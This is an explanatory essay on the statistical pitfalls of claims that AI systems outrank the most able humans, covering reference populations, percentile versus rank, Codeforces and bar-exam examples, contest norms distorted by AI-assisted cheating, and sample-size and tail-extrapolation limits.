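# Statistical pitfalls in ranking AI systems against the most able humans

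## What a percentile claim about an AI says

Developers and commentators often rank an AI system against people, saying that it outperforms 99 per cent of test-takers or that only a handful of specialists do better. One such claim concerns Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests and rates the contestants. It uses a version of the Elo method used in chess, in which the difference between two contestants' ratings gives the expected result when they compete. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think* (February 2026), Google announced an upgrade to its Gemini model's mode for hard reasoning problems and credited it with "a staggering Elo of 3455 on Codeforces". Google did not compare this rating with those of people, but commentators widely reported that only seven active human programmers had a higher one.

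AI systems have since gone further. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reported a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students in which the best human scored 498.27. There is little dispute that such systems are capable, but what a rank tells us about them depends on definitions that news reports tend to skip.

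### Percentile, rank and reference population

A percentile is the percentage of a stated group of people who score below a given score. (The *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, uses "percentile" for the score itself and "percentile rank" for the percentage, but few people outside the profession make this distinction.) A rank counts from the top, so eighth place means seven people score higher. Converting between a rank and a percentile requires knowing the size of the group. If *k* people out of *N* score higher than the system, and nobody ties with it, its percentile is 100 × (1 − *k*/*N*).

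Codeforces user 123gjweq2 (2024) worked out *N* for the site in *2024 Codeforces Rating Distribution + rating percentiles*, counting 89,352 active users, meaning those with at least six contests in all and some participation in the past six months. With seven people ahead of it in a group of that size, Deep Think would be at about the 99.99th percentile.

The percentile that "top ten" represents therefore depends on the size of the field. In a field of 500 specialists, the top ten are at or above the 98th percentile, while in a field of 100,000 they are at or above the 99.99th. Similarly, a system that outperforms 99 per cent of people has five people ahead of it in the smaller field and a thousand in the larger one. Among the Codeforces users of 2024, it would have had nearly 900 people ahead of it.

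The meaning of a percentile also depends on who is in the reference population, the group against which a score is ranked. Test developers can seldom test this whole population, so they test a smaller group chosen to represent it, called a norm sample, and use the results to estimate the spread of scores in the whole population. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, as quoted in the course notes *Norms and Standardized Scores*, call for norms that "refer to clearly described populations".

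Some AI researchers do describe the people they compare systems with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities) by giving a system and a large sample of people the same tasks. The tasks would cover ten areas, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and the result in each would be the percentage of people the system outperforms. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, so a score at the 99th percentile would mean that the system outperforms about 99% of those adults in that area.

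Codeforces has no norm sample in this sense, because its users chose to join. NCME uses the term "user norms" for such figures, which describe a set of test-takers that "does not represent a well-defined reference population". These statistics can still be accurate about the people in that set.

### Distance from the average

Ranks and percentiles discard distance. A leaderboard from Codeforces, dating from after 21 March 2026, has a leader with a rating of 3792, a sixth-placed user at 3470 and a seventh at 3415. Deep Think's 3455 would fall between the last two. It would trail sixth place by 15 points and first place by 337, and the rank of seventh reveals neither gap. (It would also be seventh now and no longer eighth, though nothing about the February score had changed.)

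The usual unit for such distances is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. A score's distance in SDs is the score minus the average, divided by the SD. If scores follow a normal distribution, the common symmetrical bell curve, this distance determines the percentile. National Academies Press' *Glossary* puts about 68 per cent of values within 1 SD of the average and nearly all within 3. Claims about the most able humans concern the few people beyond that range, in the far end, or tail, of the distribution.

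| Standing in a normal distribution | Share of people above | Distance above the average | People above, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 1 in 100 | 2.33 SD | 80 million |
| 99.9th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 SD | 8 million |
| 99.99th percentile | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 SD | 800,000 |
| One in a million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 SD | 8,000 |
| Ten people in the world | 1 in 800 million | about 6 SD | 10 |

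In a normal distribution, each tenfold gain in rarity at the top requires a slightly smaller increase in score than the one before. Moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th takes 0.76 SD, and moving from there to the 99.99th takes 0.63 SD. Among 100,000 people, that 0.63 SD separates roughly hundredth place from tenth, so a modest error in estimating a score can produce a large error in rank.

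Some real scores, such as Codeforces ratings, do not follow a bell curve. In the 2024 data, the average rating was 1205 and the SD was 378, so a rating of 3000 was about 4.75 SD above the average. By the table, about one user in a million should score that high. But 123gjweq2 found that 3000 was at the 99.93rd percentile, which means that about seven active users in 10,000 had reached it, some 700 times as many as expected under a normal distribution. Deep Think's 3455 is nearly 6 SD above the same average. By the table, only ten people on Earth should be that far above average, but Codeforces had several among fewer than 100,000 active users. Moving from "six SD above the average" to "one of the ten best in the world" therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

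### Two ways to read a score

A percentile claim, such as "better than 99 per cent of people", is norm-referenced, meaning that it compares a score with other people's scores. A criterion-referenced claim compares the score with a described skill or body of knowledge, such as the claim that a system solves a particular problem, or 90 per cent of problems of that kind.

The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the distinction between ranking test-takers and measuring their mastery in 1963, as James Popham recounts in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). Glaser had tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War, when ranking them made sense because the military had few openings and wanted the highest scorers. He later worked on teaching materials that their designers revised until almost every student learned almost everything. Ranking near-perfect scores was pointless,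 so Glaser proposed asking how much of the material a student had mastered. Popham gives the example of a spelling test on a list of 250 hard words. A student who spells 90 per cent of them correctly has mastered 90 per cent of the list, regardless of who else takes the test. The same student may be at the 30th, the 78th or the 98th percentile, depending on how well the norm group can spell.

Popham adds that no test is norm-referenced or criterion-referenced in itself; only the interpretation of a score is. The result that Ginsburg reported can be interpreted both ways, since the system earned 89 per cent of the available points and beat every human contestant. The two facts would leave rather different impressions if reported separately.

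"Gold-medal level", a phrase Google used to describe Deep Think's mathematics, is a relative standard, although it sounds like a fixed level of skill. Olympiads award gold to roughly the best twelfth of contestants, so the score needed depends on the problems and on who competes. At the IOI, the threshold was 438.3 points in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026, so a score of 400 would have won gold only in 2026.

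Readers who learn that a system solved a problem still don't know how many people could have solved it. If they learn instead that it outranks nearly everyone in a group, they don't know what it can do unless they already know what those people can do. Once a system has passed every person in the group, its rank among them cannot improve, even if it goes on to solve more problems.

### From a score to the top of the field

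People who quote a rank usually care about the ability behind it. A contest score is evidence of this latent ability, which testers want to measure but can only infer from answers. The ability matters because of what it lets someone do outside the contest. "Deep Think has a rating that only seven people exceed" becomes "Deep Think is among the top handful of programmers alive" a sentence or two later.

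Measurement specialists expect anyone who reads a score in a particular way to give what NCME calls a validity argument, an explicit case that evidence and theory support the reading. For the step from a high score to "among the top handful in the field", the case needs five premises:

1. The people compared are the field.
2. The evidence fixes the system's position among them precisely enough.
3. The system took the test on terms comparable with theirs.
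4. Its score reflects the same ability as a person's score does.
5. That ability is what makes someone a leader of the field.

The argument needs all five at once. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each, and who treats them as independent, should be only 59 per cent sure that they all hold. (The conclusion might still be true for some other reason.)

On its own, a percentile shows only where an AI's rating falls in a particular list of ratings. Applying it to a whole profession or discipline assumes that the people on the list represent that field. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten of their areas, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, since no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability.

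The precision needed depends on the claim. On the Codeforces leaderboard from after 21 March 2026, a rating 100 points higher than Deep Think's would take fifth place, and one 100 points lower would take tenth. All three ratings would be far inside the top 1 per cent. An uncertainty of 100 points would therefore not affect the claim "better than 99 per cent of active users", but it would make "seventh" much less reliable.

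Whether a comparison is on equal terms depends on time, tools, the number of attempts and whether the problems are new. Burnell and colleagues ask that people and machines get the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The system that Ginsburg described worked within the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) describes Deep Think's rating as the company's own calculation from single attempts at 222 past problems. The people on the leaderboard earned their ratings in live contests. Unequal terms can make a system look better or worse than it is, and in either case its score would not belong in the same ranking as the people's scores.

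Even if a machine and people take a test under identical conditions, the same score can support different conclusions about their ability. A pocket calculator could come first in an arithmetic exam with the same questions and time limit as the human candidates. If a child had earned that score, examiners would infer a gift for numbers and expect the child to do well at algebra, but they would not infer this about the calculator. The inference from score to ability rests on experience with people, and the fourth premise extends it to a machine.

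The last premise connects the ability to standing in the field, and the argument fails if "field" has a narrow meaning in the first premise and a broad one in the conclusion. If the field is competitive programming, leadership consists almost entirely in the ability to solve contest problems, and the people on the leaderboard are plausibly the right people, but the conclusion is only about a competitive pastime. A conclusion about software engineering or computer science would be far more interesting, but it would also require evidence that the leaders of those professions are among the people with ratings, and that they became leaders through skill at short, well-defined problems with known answers.

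## Which people the AI is compared with

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4, then its newest model, had scored in about the top 10 per cent of test-takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of the exam's 400 points come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, and most of those states require 270 to pass. The result is an unusually clear example of how one score can have several percentiles, depending on which test-takers it is compared with.

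### One score, four percentiles

The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. The researchers who ran the simulated exam mentioned only a percentile chart from a recent sitting. One chart that fits is from Illinois, which had its own similar exam at the time. It puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile in February 2019. But February is an unusual sitting, because many of the candidates failed in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 Illinois candidates had taken the exam before. On the Illinois chart for July 2018, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

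| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from charts that Illinois published. The other two are estimates, because nobody publishes percentiles for first-time takers. The examiners do publish first-time takers' average on the multiple-choice half, 143.8 out of 200, and they scale the essay half to have about the same average and standard deviation (SD), so the average for the whole exam should be about 287.6. The SD for each half comes from the published results of all July candidates, on the assumption that first-time takers vary about as much. The SD for the whole exam comes from New York's pass mark and pass rate,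 since the average and the share of people below any one score determine the SD of a normal distribution. GPT-4's percentile is the share of the normal distribution below its score.

To estimate the percentile among people who passed, one deletes everyone below 270 from this curve. Of every 100 first-time takers, about 62 score below GPT-4, but about 30 of those 62 fail. That leaves 70 people, 32 of them below GPT-4, and a percentile of about 46. The essay percentile falls much further. GPT-4's essay score was 140, just above the 135 that is half the pass mark, so most of the candidates whose essays it had beaten drop out of the comparison. (Treating 135 as a pass mark is an approximation, because a candidate can do badly on one half and still pass the exam.)

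All of these percentiles depend on the score of 298 being correct. The multiple-choice part is reliable, since a repeat of the test gave 75.6 per cent correct answers, against 75.7 per cent originally. The essay part is less certain, because the lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays did not report using an official marking scheme or having an examiner's training. With nine fewer points on the essays, GPT-4 would have placed at the 31st percentile of July takers on that half. Its multiple-choice result also varied with the prompt. GPT-4 placed at the 64th percentile of first-time takers when simply asked to answer each question, and at the 87th when the prompt included sample questions and answers. That gap is wider than the one between February takers and first-time takers in the table.

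None of the four groups is simply the correct one. February candidates are real test-takers, and GPT-4 scored higher than about 90 per cent of them. The mistake was to read "test-takers" as "aspiring lawyers" or even "lawyers". First-time takers are closer to a year's law graduates, because nobody appears in that group twice. People who passed are closer still to the profession, but the exam selected them by the same score being compared. A system that scored exactly 270 would rank at the bottom of that group despite meeting the same standard as everyone else in it. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, so a middling rank among those who passed may reflect how hard people studied more than how well they know the law.

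### What each population can tell us

The same choice arises for any skill. A comparison with all adults shows how unusual an ability is and whether an ordinary person might benefit from the system's help. It sets a low standard for specialised skills, though. Most adults have never studied law, so a mediocre law student would outscore nearly all of them on a bar exam. Someone deciding whether to use a system in place of a lawyer or a programmer needs a comparison with trained practitioners, ideally on tasks from their work.

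Contest entrants are a convenient comparison group because organisers keep good records, and a percentile among them shows roughly where a system would have placed. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a Codeforces rating of 1258, the 62nd percentile, for an early version of the o1 model and 1673, the 89th percentile, for a later one. Current systems rate far higher. *FAIR* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI's effect on programming contests, lists the ten tiers into which Codeforces sorts its users, from "newbie" to "legendary grandmaster". A rating of 1258 falls in the second-lowest tier, yet it is higher than most users' ratings because many people on Codeforces are beginners or are practising for job interviews.

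The way a rating is calculated also affects how an AI system ranks against people. *ALE-Bench* (2025) tested AI systems on problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, and found that OpenAI's o4-mini-high model had a rating that would put it in the top 11.8 per cent of human contestants. The paper warns that this probably overstates the model's skill, because the rating rewards high scores without penalising low ones, and the model's results were spread differently from those of people with similar ratings.

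Active elite competitors are the right comparison group for testing whether a system can beat the best people now competing. Weaker members of the group affect the system's percentile but not its rank. A claim that the system is among the top handful depends on which strong people are missing from the list, since adding them can only lower its rank or leave it unchanged. Seven people were ahead of Deep Think in February. If each of them had an equally able counterpart who didn't enter, 14 people would have been ahead of it had everyone competed.

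How many of the most able people are missing from a contest depends on the skill. Contest programming takes years of practice, so few people who have never competed could join the top ten, although some retired champions probably could. For software engineering in general, most of the strongest people may never have entered a contest. The IOI also has an age restriction, so the people Ginsburg's system outscored did not include former medallists who have since improved.

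### Educated adults or everyone

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing adults with at least an upper secondary education, a compromise between testing all adults and testing only trained practitioners. They want to know how AI systems would perform in real situations, which require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and sharpen through formal schooling. They ask for a demographically representative sample but don't specify which country or countries it should represent.

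The schooling requirement affects the middle of the scale more than the top. Suppose that 40 per cent of adults lack this education, and that all of them would score below some AI system. If the system is at the 50th percentile of the DeepMind sample, it is at the 70th among all adults. If it is at the 99th percentile of the sample, it is at the 99.4th among all adults, which is hardly a different claim. For a system that good, it matters much more whether the sample includes any of the most able people. (Burnell and colleagues considered comparing systems with the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to quantify.)

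Ten separate percentiles also cannot be read as one overall percentile. Burnell and colleagues interpret a score above the median in all ten areas as a sign that the system can match at least half of the sample. But a different half may fall below the median in each area, and far fewer than half of people are above it in all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but a system with this profile would still be more unusual than "better than half" suggests.

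Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the whole world population, including young children and people with dementia. They rate questions and not people. If *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, its level is

*L* = −log(*p*) ÷ log(*B*),

or minus the logarithm of *p* to the base *B*. With a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, one in a thousand a level 3 question, and one in 100,000 a level 5 question. A system's level on such a scale would show how rare its ability is among people, and results from different tests would be comparable.

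The levels come from an earlier scheme, ADeLe, which describes in words what questions at each level demand on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and attention. ADeLe assumes a base of 10 throughout, so each step up should make success ten times rarer. Romero and colleagues tested this assumption using text-only questions with recorded human success rates. Their main sources were two international school tests, PISA (for 15-year-olds) and TIMSS (for children of about 10 and 14), a set of short reasoning tests called ICAR, and a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older Britons.

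None of these groups represents humanity. Most of the people in the main ICAR sample were students, and about three-quarters lived in the United States. To correct for this, Romero and colleagues used language models. They gave a model each question, a description of the people who had taken the test and their success rate, and asked what percentage of the world's population would answer correctly. One PISA question, for example, asks for a man's walking speed given the length of his steps, and 19 per cent of the 15-year-olds got it right. To adjust that figure, a model has to allow for adults who have forgotten their algebra and people who never learned any, among other things.

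Nobody knows the true success rate for the world, so Romero and colleagues tested the models on a smaller extrapolation. They gave five models the success rate of a subgroup, such as the men or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample. The average error was 0.03 to 0.04 (3 to 4 percentage points) on ICAR and 0.12 to 0.16 on TIMSS. Using the subgroup's own rate as the estimate gives errors of 0.068 on ICAR and 0.129 on TIMSS. The models roughly halved the error on ICAR, but only two of the five reduced it on TIMSS, both by a small margin.

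The accuracy of the models' TIMSS estimates also varied by country. Their estimates correlated moderately with the actual difficulty of the questions (about 0.59) in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but hardly at all (about 0.02) in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the second group's cultural distance from the models' training data. This is a weakness in a world scale, since most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

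The models' estimates of the world population's success rate also differed. On TIMSS questions, one model's estimates differed from the schoolchildren's results by about 9 percentage points on average, and those of the other four by 43 to 45. If all five models were given the same questions, the other four models' estimates must have differed from the first model's by more than 30 points on average.

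### Can school tests calibrate the top of the scale?

Romero and colleagues used the models' estimates to fit a separate base, *B*, for each ability. They plotted the questions' estimated difficulty against their ADeLe level, drew a line through the averages, and took 10 to the power of the line's slope as the base. The last column of the table uses their rule that one person in *B*⁵ can answer a level 5 question.

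| Scale | Fitted base | People who could answer a level 5 question |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | 1 in 33 million |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 13,500 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 | 1 in 320 |
| Atypicality (how unusual the task is) | 3.0 | 1 in 240 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 16 |
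| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 1 in 10 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 3 |

If these bases are even roughly right, "level 5" means very different things on different scales, and the uniform base of 10 must be dropped. But the top and bottom rows are both suspect. It would be strange if schoolchildren's answers could reveal what one person in 33 million can do, or if a third of humanity, including small children, could solve the hardest grade of spatial problem. Romero and colleagues conclude that the low-base scales need harder questions at the top.

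The data provide little evidence about any level that only one person in 100,000 reaches. ICAR and the UK Biobank test are entirely multiple-choice. When a question has four options, a quarter of blind guesses will be right, so the success rate seldom falls far below 25 per cent, which is level 0.6 with a base of 10. The PISA question about walking speed requires a written answer, and 19 per cent of the 15-year-olds got it right, which is still only level 0.7. The higher levels depend on the language models' adjustments and on extending a line beyond the questions that people have answered.

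An average error of 3 percentage points in the estimated share of people who can answer a question is small if half of people can answer it, but if only one in 100,000 can, the error is 3,000 times the quantity being estimated. An error that size could make a level 5 question look like one of about level 1.5. School and reasoning tests can therefore help to calibrate the lower levels, where most people differ from one another. Calibrating the upper levels would require results on hard questions from people who have a real chance of solving them, and a defensible estimate of how rare those people are.

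### How norms age

Norms describe people at a particular time. Romero and colleagues ask the models about the world in 2025, but their TIMSS results date from 2003 and 2011 and their PISA results from 2009, so the models have to correct for changes in schools since then. Contest ratings are more current because every round updates them, but some of the recent results come from people who were using AI.

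In September 2024 MikeMirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, announced a ban on using AI to solve problems during contests. In reply to a user who thought AI-written code would be almost impossible to detect, the founder conceded that online "we cannot enforce all the rules strictly". Pan and colleagues examined the records of 336 rated Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025 and found that official removals did not jump after the ban. Removals were 2 to 3 per cent of participants in the two easiest divisions, about 1.8 per cent in the second division and 0.18 per cent in the first.

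Other signs did change. The share of correct solutions written in Python rose markedly, and in several kinds of contest many more people submitted correct solutions at almost perfectly regular intervals, as an automated process might. Neither sign proves that anyone cheated, and people can take up Python for other reasons. But the organisers Pan and colleagues interviewed described the same problem, and one knew of users who had relied on AI in thirty contests without triggering an automatic warning. The contestant chenhongrui reported that seven of the top ten in one second-division round had been caught using AI, and wondered how many lower down had used it undetected.

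The very top of the ratings probably has a smaller share of AI-assisted accounts than the middle. Removals are rarest in the first division, and in a survey of 207 contestants by Pan and colleagues, those with higher ratings reported using AI less. However, claims about top ranks are more sensitive to such accounts. Among the 89,352 active users of 2024, fifty AI-assisted accounts above a system would lower its percentile by less than 0.06, which makes no practical difference to a claim of "better than 99 per cent", but just two would turn a true sixth place into eighth.

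AI use by contestants can bias the comparison in either direction. Assisted accounts that finish above an AI system make it look worse than it would against unaided people. But they also take rating points from the honest contestants they beat, because under Elo-type ratings one side's gain is largely the other's loss. If the developer calculated the system's rating only once, from past problems, that rating stays fixed while the honest contestants' ratings fall, so the system overtakes people whose skill has not changed.

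The contests are also changing. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) found that three AI models had much lower ratings on recent Codeforces rounds than on slightly older ones. The rating of o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to about 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points to about 1400. The paper suggests that problem-setters had begun to choose problems that are difficult for AI, to limit cheating. This is plausible, because some setters told Pan and colleagues that they replaced easy problems that a model could solve instantly. Alternatively, the models may have seen some of the older problems in training.

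AI use can also change how honest people compete. Um_nik, one of the ten highest-rated contestants on the 2026 leaderboard, described a round in which a problem worth 4,500 points got more correct solutions than one worth 3,000, and blamed cheating with AI. Many participants saw the running totals, assumed that the 4,500-point problem was easy, and skipped the 3,000-point problem, which they had a better chance of solving. Their scores in that round would be a poor norm to measure anyone against.

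Supervised contests avoid most of this problem. Pan and colleagues note that IOI organisers search the contestants and keep them off the internet. *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026) reports that AI has left student performance in supervised mathematics contests more or less unchanged. In Canada's take-home qualifying test, by contrast, the score needed to advance rose to a perfect one for the first time, and the organisers discontinued the test over concerns about cheating. Its 2026 edition ran for a week, and 66 students submitted work (Canadian Mathematical Society, 2026). Supervised contests cover a narrower group, however, since only people who qualify and can travel take part. Ratings from before AI became good at contests would also avoid the problem, but they leave out everyone who has joined or improved since.

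Some organisers have kept extending their bans. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC Due to Technological Advancement* (2024) tightened the rules for lower-level contests, although the company judged that AI was not yet significantly affecting ratings overall. The company exempted its top-level contests, where it planned to set only problems that AI could not solve. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement* (2025) ended that exemption. The organisers of LakeCTF, a computer security contest at the Swiss university EPFL, explain in *The no-LLM policy* that they banned AI because the most competitive strategy had become improving one's AI agents rather than one's own skills.

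In a July 2026 update to *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC*, AtCoder said it was considering separate "human only" and "with AI" divisions for its longer optimisation contests. That would split one reference population into two. A system could rank first among unaided people and much lower among people using AI, and both ranks would be accurate.

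## Estimating rare ability from a limited sample

Even when the reference population is well chosen, researchers can usually test only a small part of it. A few dozen people are enough to estimate the average and standard deviation fairly well, but a group of that size will probably include nobody from the top 1 per cent. Even if an AI system outscores everyone tested, many people in the wider population may still be better.

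### When a system beats everyone tested

Suppose that a share *p* of the population is better than the system, and that researchers draw *n* people at random. Ignoring ties, each person has a probability of 1 − *p* of scoring below the system, so the probability that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean sweep would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would give such a result less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

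*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on *p*, meaning that researchers who always used this method would set the bound too low in at most one study in twenty. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

If a system beats all 36 people in a sample, the upper bound on the share of the population who would beat it is 8 per cent. Its developer could truthfully say that it outperformed every participant, but the result would only support the claim that it is better than 92 per cent of the population.

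A larger sample gives a tighter bound. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate various behaviors are in various situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each person rated 50 combinations on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to predict the average rating of every combination. Its predictions differed from the group's averages by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 people's own ratings did, and the paper reports this as the "100th percentile".

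With *n* = 555, the bound is 0.54 per cent. The result therefore supports "better than about 99.5 per cent of people", and well over a million American adults could still be better.

Even that figure depends on a small advantage, because GPT-4.5 could answer to two decimal places while the participants had to use whole numbers. When Strimling and colleagues rounded its answers, its average error rose to 0.75 and two of the 555 people did better. With two people ahead, the bound rises from about 3/*n* to about 6.3/*n*, or 1.1 per cent here, which is just too high to support "top 1 per cent". Three later models did slightly worse on the same terms, with Gemini 2.5 Pro beating 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0 per cent.

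### Predicting an average

The choice of target matters more than the rounding. The participants gave their own opinions, while the models had to predict the group's average. Someone who hates eating on a bus would have a large error on that question even if they knew exactly what other people think of it. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge whether something is appropriate mostly report what they believe the shared norm is. That is probably true of many answers, but personal taste and careless clicking also add to a person's error, and the study doesn't separate them from ignorance of the norm. Strimling and colleagues suggest giving people the prediction task as well, which would settle the question.

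Scoring against an average also favours a system trained on text by a great many people, because individual quirks largely cancel out in the average. A committee of ten typical participants would have the same advantage. If participants' deviations from the group average were independent, the committee's average ratings would have less than a third of one participant's typical error. The committee could well outrank all 555 individuals even if none of the ten were unusually perceptive. A system that outranks them all has shown that it can predict a consensus, which is useful but not the same as having the social insight of the most perceptive person in a crowd.

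A small average error can also include large individual errors. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, but people rated it 7.72. It predicted 2.73 for reading in church, which people rated 6.43. Most of the people who rated those two combinations must have come closer than GPT-4.5 did.

### How many people a claim requires

Solving the same formula for the sample size gives the number of people a system must beat, without losing to any, to justify a claim about its percentile.

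| Claim | People needed, if the system beats them all |
|---|---|
| Top 10 per cent | 29 |
| Top 1 per cent | 299 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Each row requires about ten times as many people as the row above it. These numbers are minimums, because a system that meets the claimed standard may still lose to someone. A system at the 99.5th percentile is comfortably in the top 1 per cent, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of beating all 299 people in a random sample. One loss would not disprove the claim, but the test would then be too small to establish it. Researchers need 473 people to allow for one loss and 628 to allow for two.

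Claims about rank are even harder to support. A system in the top ten of its field has at most nine people ahead of it, so the test has to rule out ten or more. If ten people are better than the system and researchers test a random fraction *f* of the field, the chance of missing all ten is about (1 − *f*)¹⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *f* is 26 per cent. The system would therefore have to beat everyone in a random sample of about 130 from a field of 500 specialists, or about 26,000 from a field of 100,000. To support the claim that it is among the ten best in the world at something everyone can do, it would have to beat about two billion people.

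All these numbers are based on the assumption that every member of the population is equally likely to take part, but the most able people often have better-paid things to do. If those who could beat the system were ten times less likely than others to volunteer, researchers would need about ten times as many participants for the same assurance. The 555 Americans came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and the organisers aimed for a balance of sex, age, politics and education. That makes the sample more representative in those four respects, but people with exceptional social judgement may still have been less likely than others to sign up.

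Screening can greatly reduce the number of people who need to take an expensive test. Suppose that a cheap preliminary test identified the top 1 per cent of a population. A system that then beat 299 people drawn at random from this group would be in the top 1 per cent of the top 1 per cent, or 1 in 10,000 overall. Researchers would have given the expensive test to 299 people instead of 29,956. However, the preliminary test may reject some people who could beat the system. If just one in 10,000 of those rejected could do so, the share of the population ahead of the system would roughly double, and researchers could not detect this from the results.

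### The best person in the sample

Some studies compare a system with the best person tested. How good that person is likely to be depends on the sample size, and the calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If a study draws *n* people at random and then one more, each of the *n* + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the last person drawn beats all the others with probability 1/(*n* + 1). That probability is also the average share of the population that is better than the best of the first *n*. The best of *n* people is therefore, on average, at the *n*/(*n* + 1) quantile, a quantile being a percentile written as a fraction. The second-best is on average at (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), and so on. Statisticians call the sorted scores order statistics.

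On average, the best of ten randomly chosen people is near the 91st percentile, and the best of 1,000 is near the 99.9th. "Better than the best human in the study" can therefore be a modest claim or a very strong one, depending on the sample size. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of skill in choosing AI experiments, recruited 24 experts. If they are a random draw from the profession, the best of them is, on average, at the 96th percentile of experts.

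Any particular panel may be well above or below that average. The best of *n* people is below the quantile *q* with probability *q*ⁿ, because all *n* have to be below it. With 24 people, the best is between the 88th and the 99.8th percentile in nine panels out of ten. If expertise were normally distributed, that range would be 1.2 to 2.9 SD above the average expert. Burnell and colleagues had reason to call the uncertainty of a maximum hard to quantify. The range of percentiles depends only on *n*, but converting it into a range of scores requires knowing the shape of the tail.

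### Extrapolating beyond the sample

Few researchers can test 30,000 people, so claims about the top 1 in 10,000 usually rest on a curve fitted to a smaller sample. The simplest method is to calculate the average and SD, assume a normal distribution, and read off the share of people above the system's score. This works badly if the distribution is not normal. For example, the Codeforces ratings above 3000 were about 700 times as common as a normal curve predicts. The average and SD mostly reflect people in the middle, so they contain little information about the tail.

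Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, uses only the highest scores. Researchers choose a high threshold, such as the 99th percentile, and record how far above it each of the remaining people scored. For a very wide class of distributions, these distances follow approximately the same family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, and the approximation improves as the threshold rises. Among people above the threshold, the share who exceed it by more than *y* is

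(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

Here *σ* sets the scale, in the units of the test, and *ξ* sets the shape. When *ξ* is negative, nobody can score more than *σ*/|*ξ*| above the threshold. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes *e*^(−*y*/*σ*), an exponential tail, where each equal step up in score removes the same proportion of the remaining people. When *ξ* is positive, the tail is a power law far from the threshold, where each doubling of the distance from the threshold removes the same proportion. Very high scores are much more common in this tail than in the other two.

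Consider a system that scores 5*σ* above the threshold, in a field of 100,000 people of whom 1,000 are above the 99th percentile.

| *ξ* | Share of those above the threshold who beat the system | People ahead of the system |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 31 |

The system's score is the same in each row, yet it would rank second, eighth or 32nd. None of the three values of *ξ* is exotic. Beyond its 99th percentile, a normal distribution behaves much as if *ξ* were −0.1. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the score is normal, behaves as if *ξ* were a little above 0.2 when that logarithm has an SD of 1. (In theory both approach *ξ* = 0 as the threshold rises, but so slowly that this is little help in practice.)

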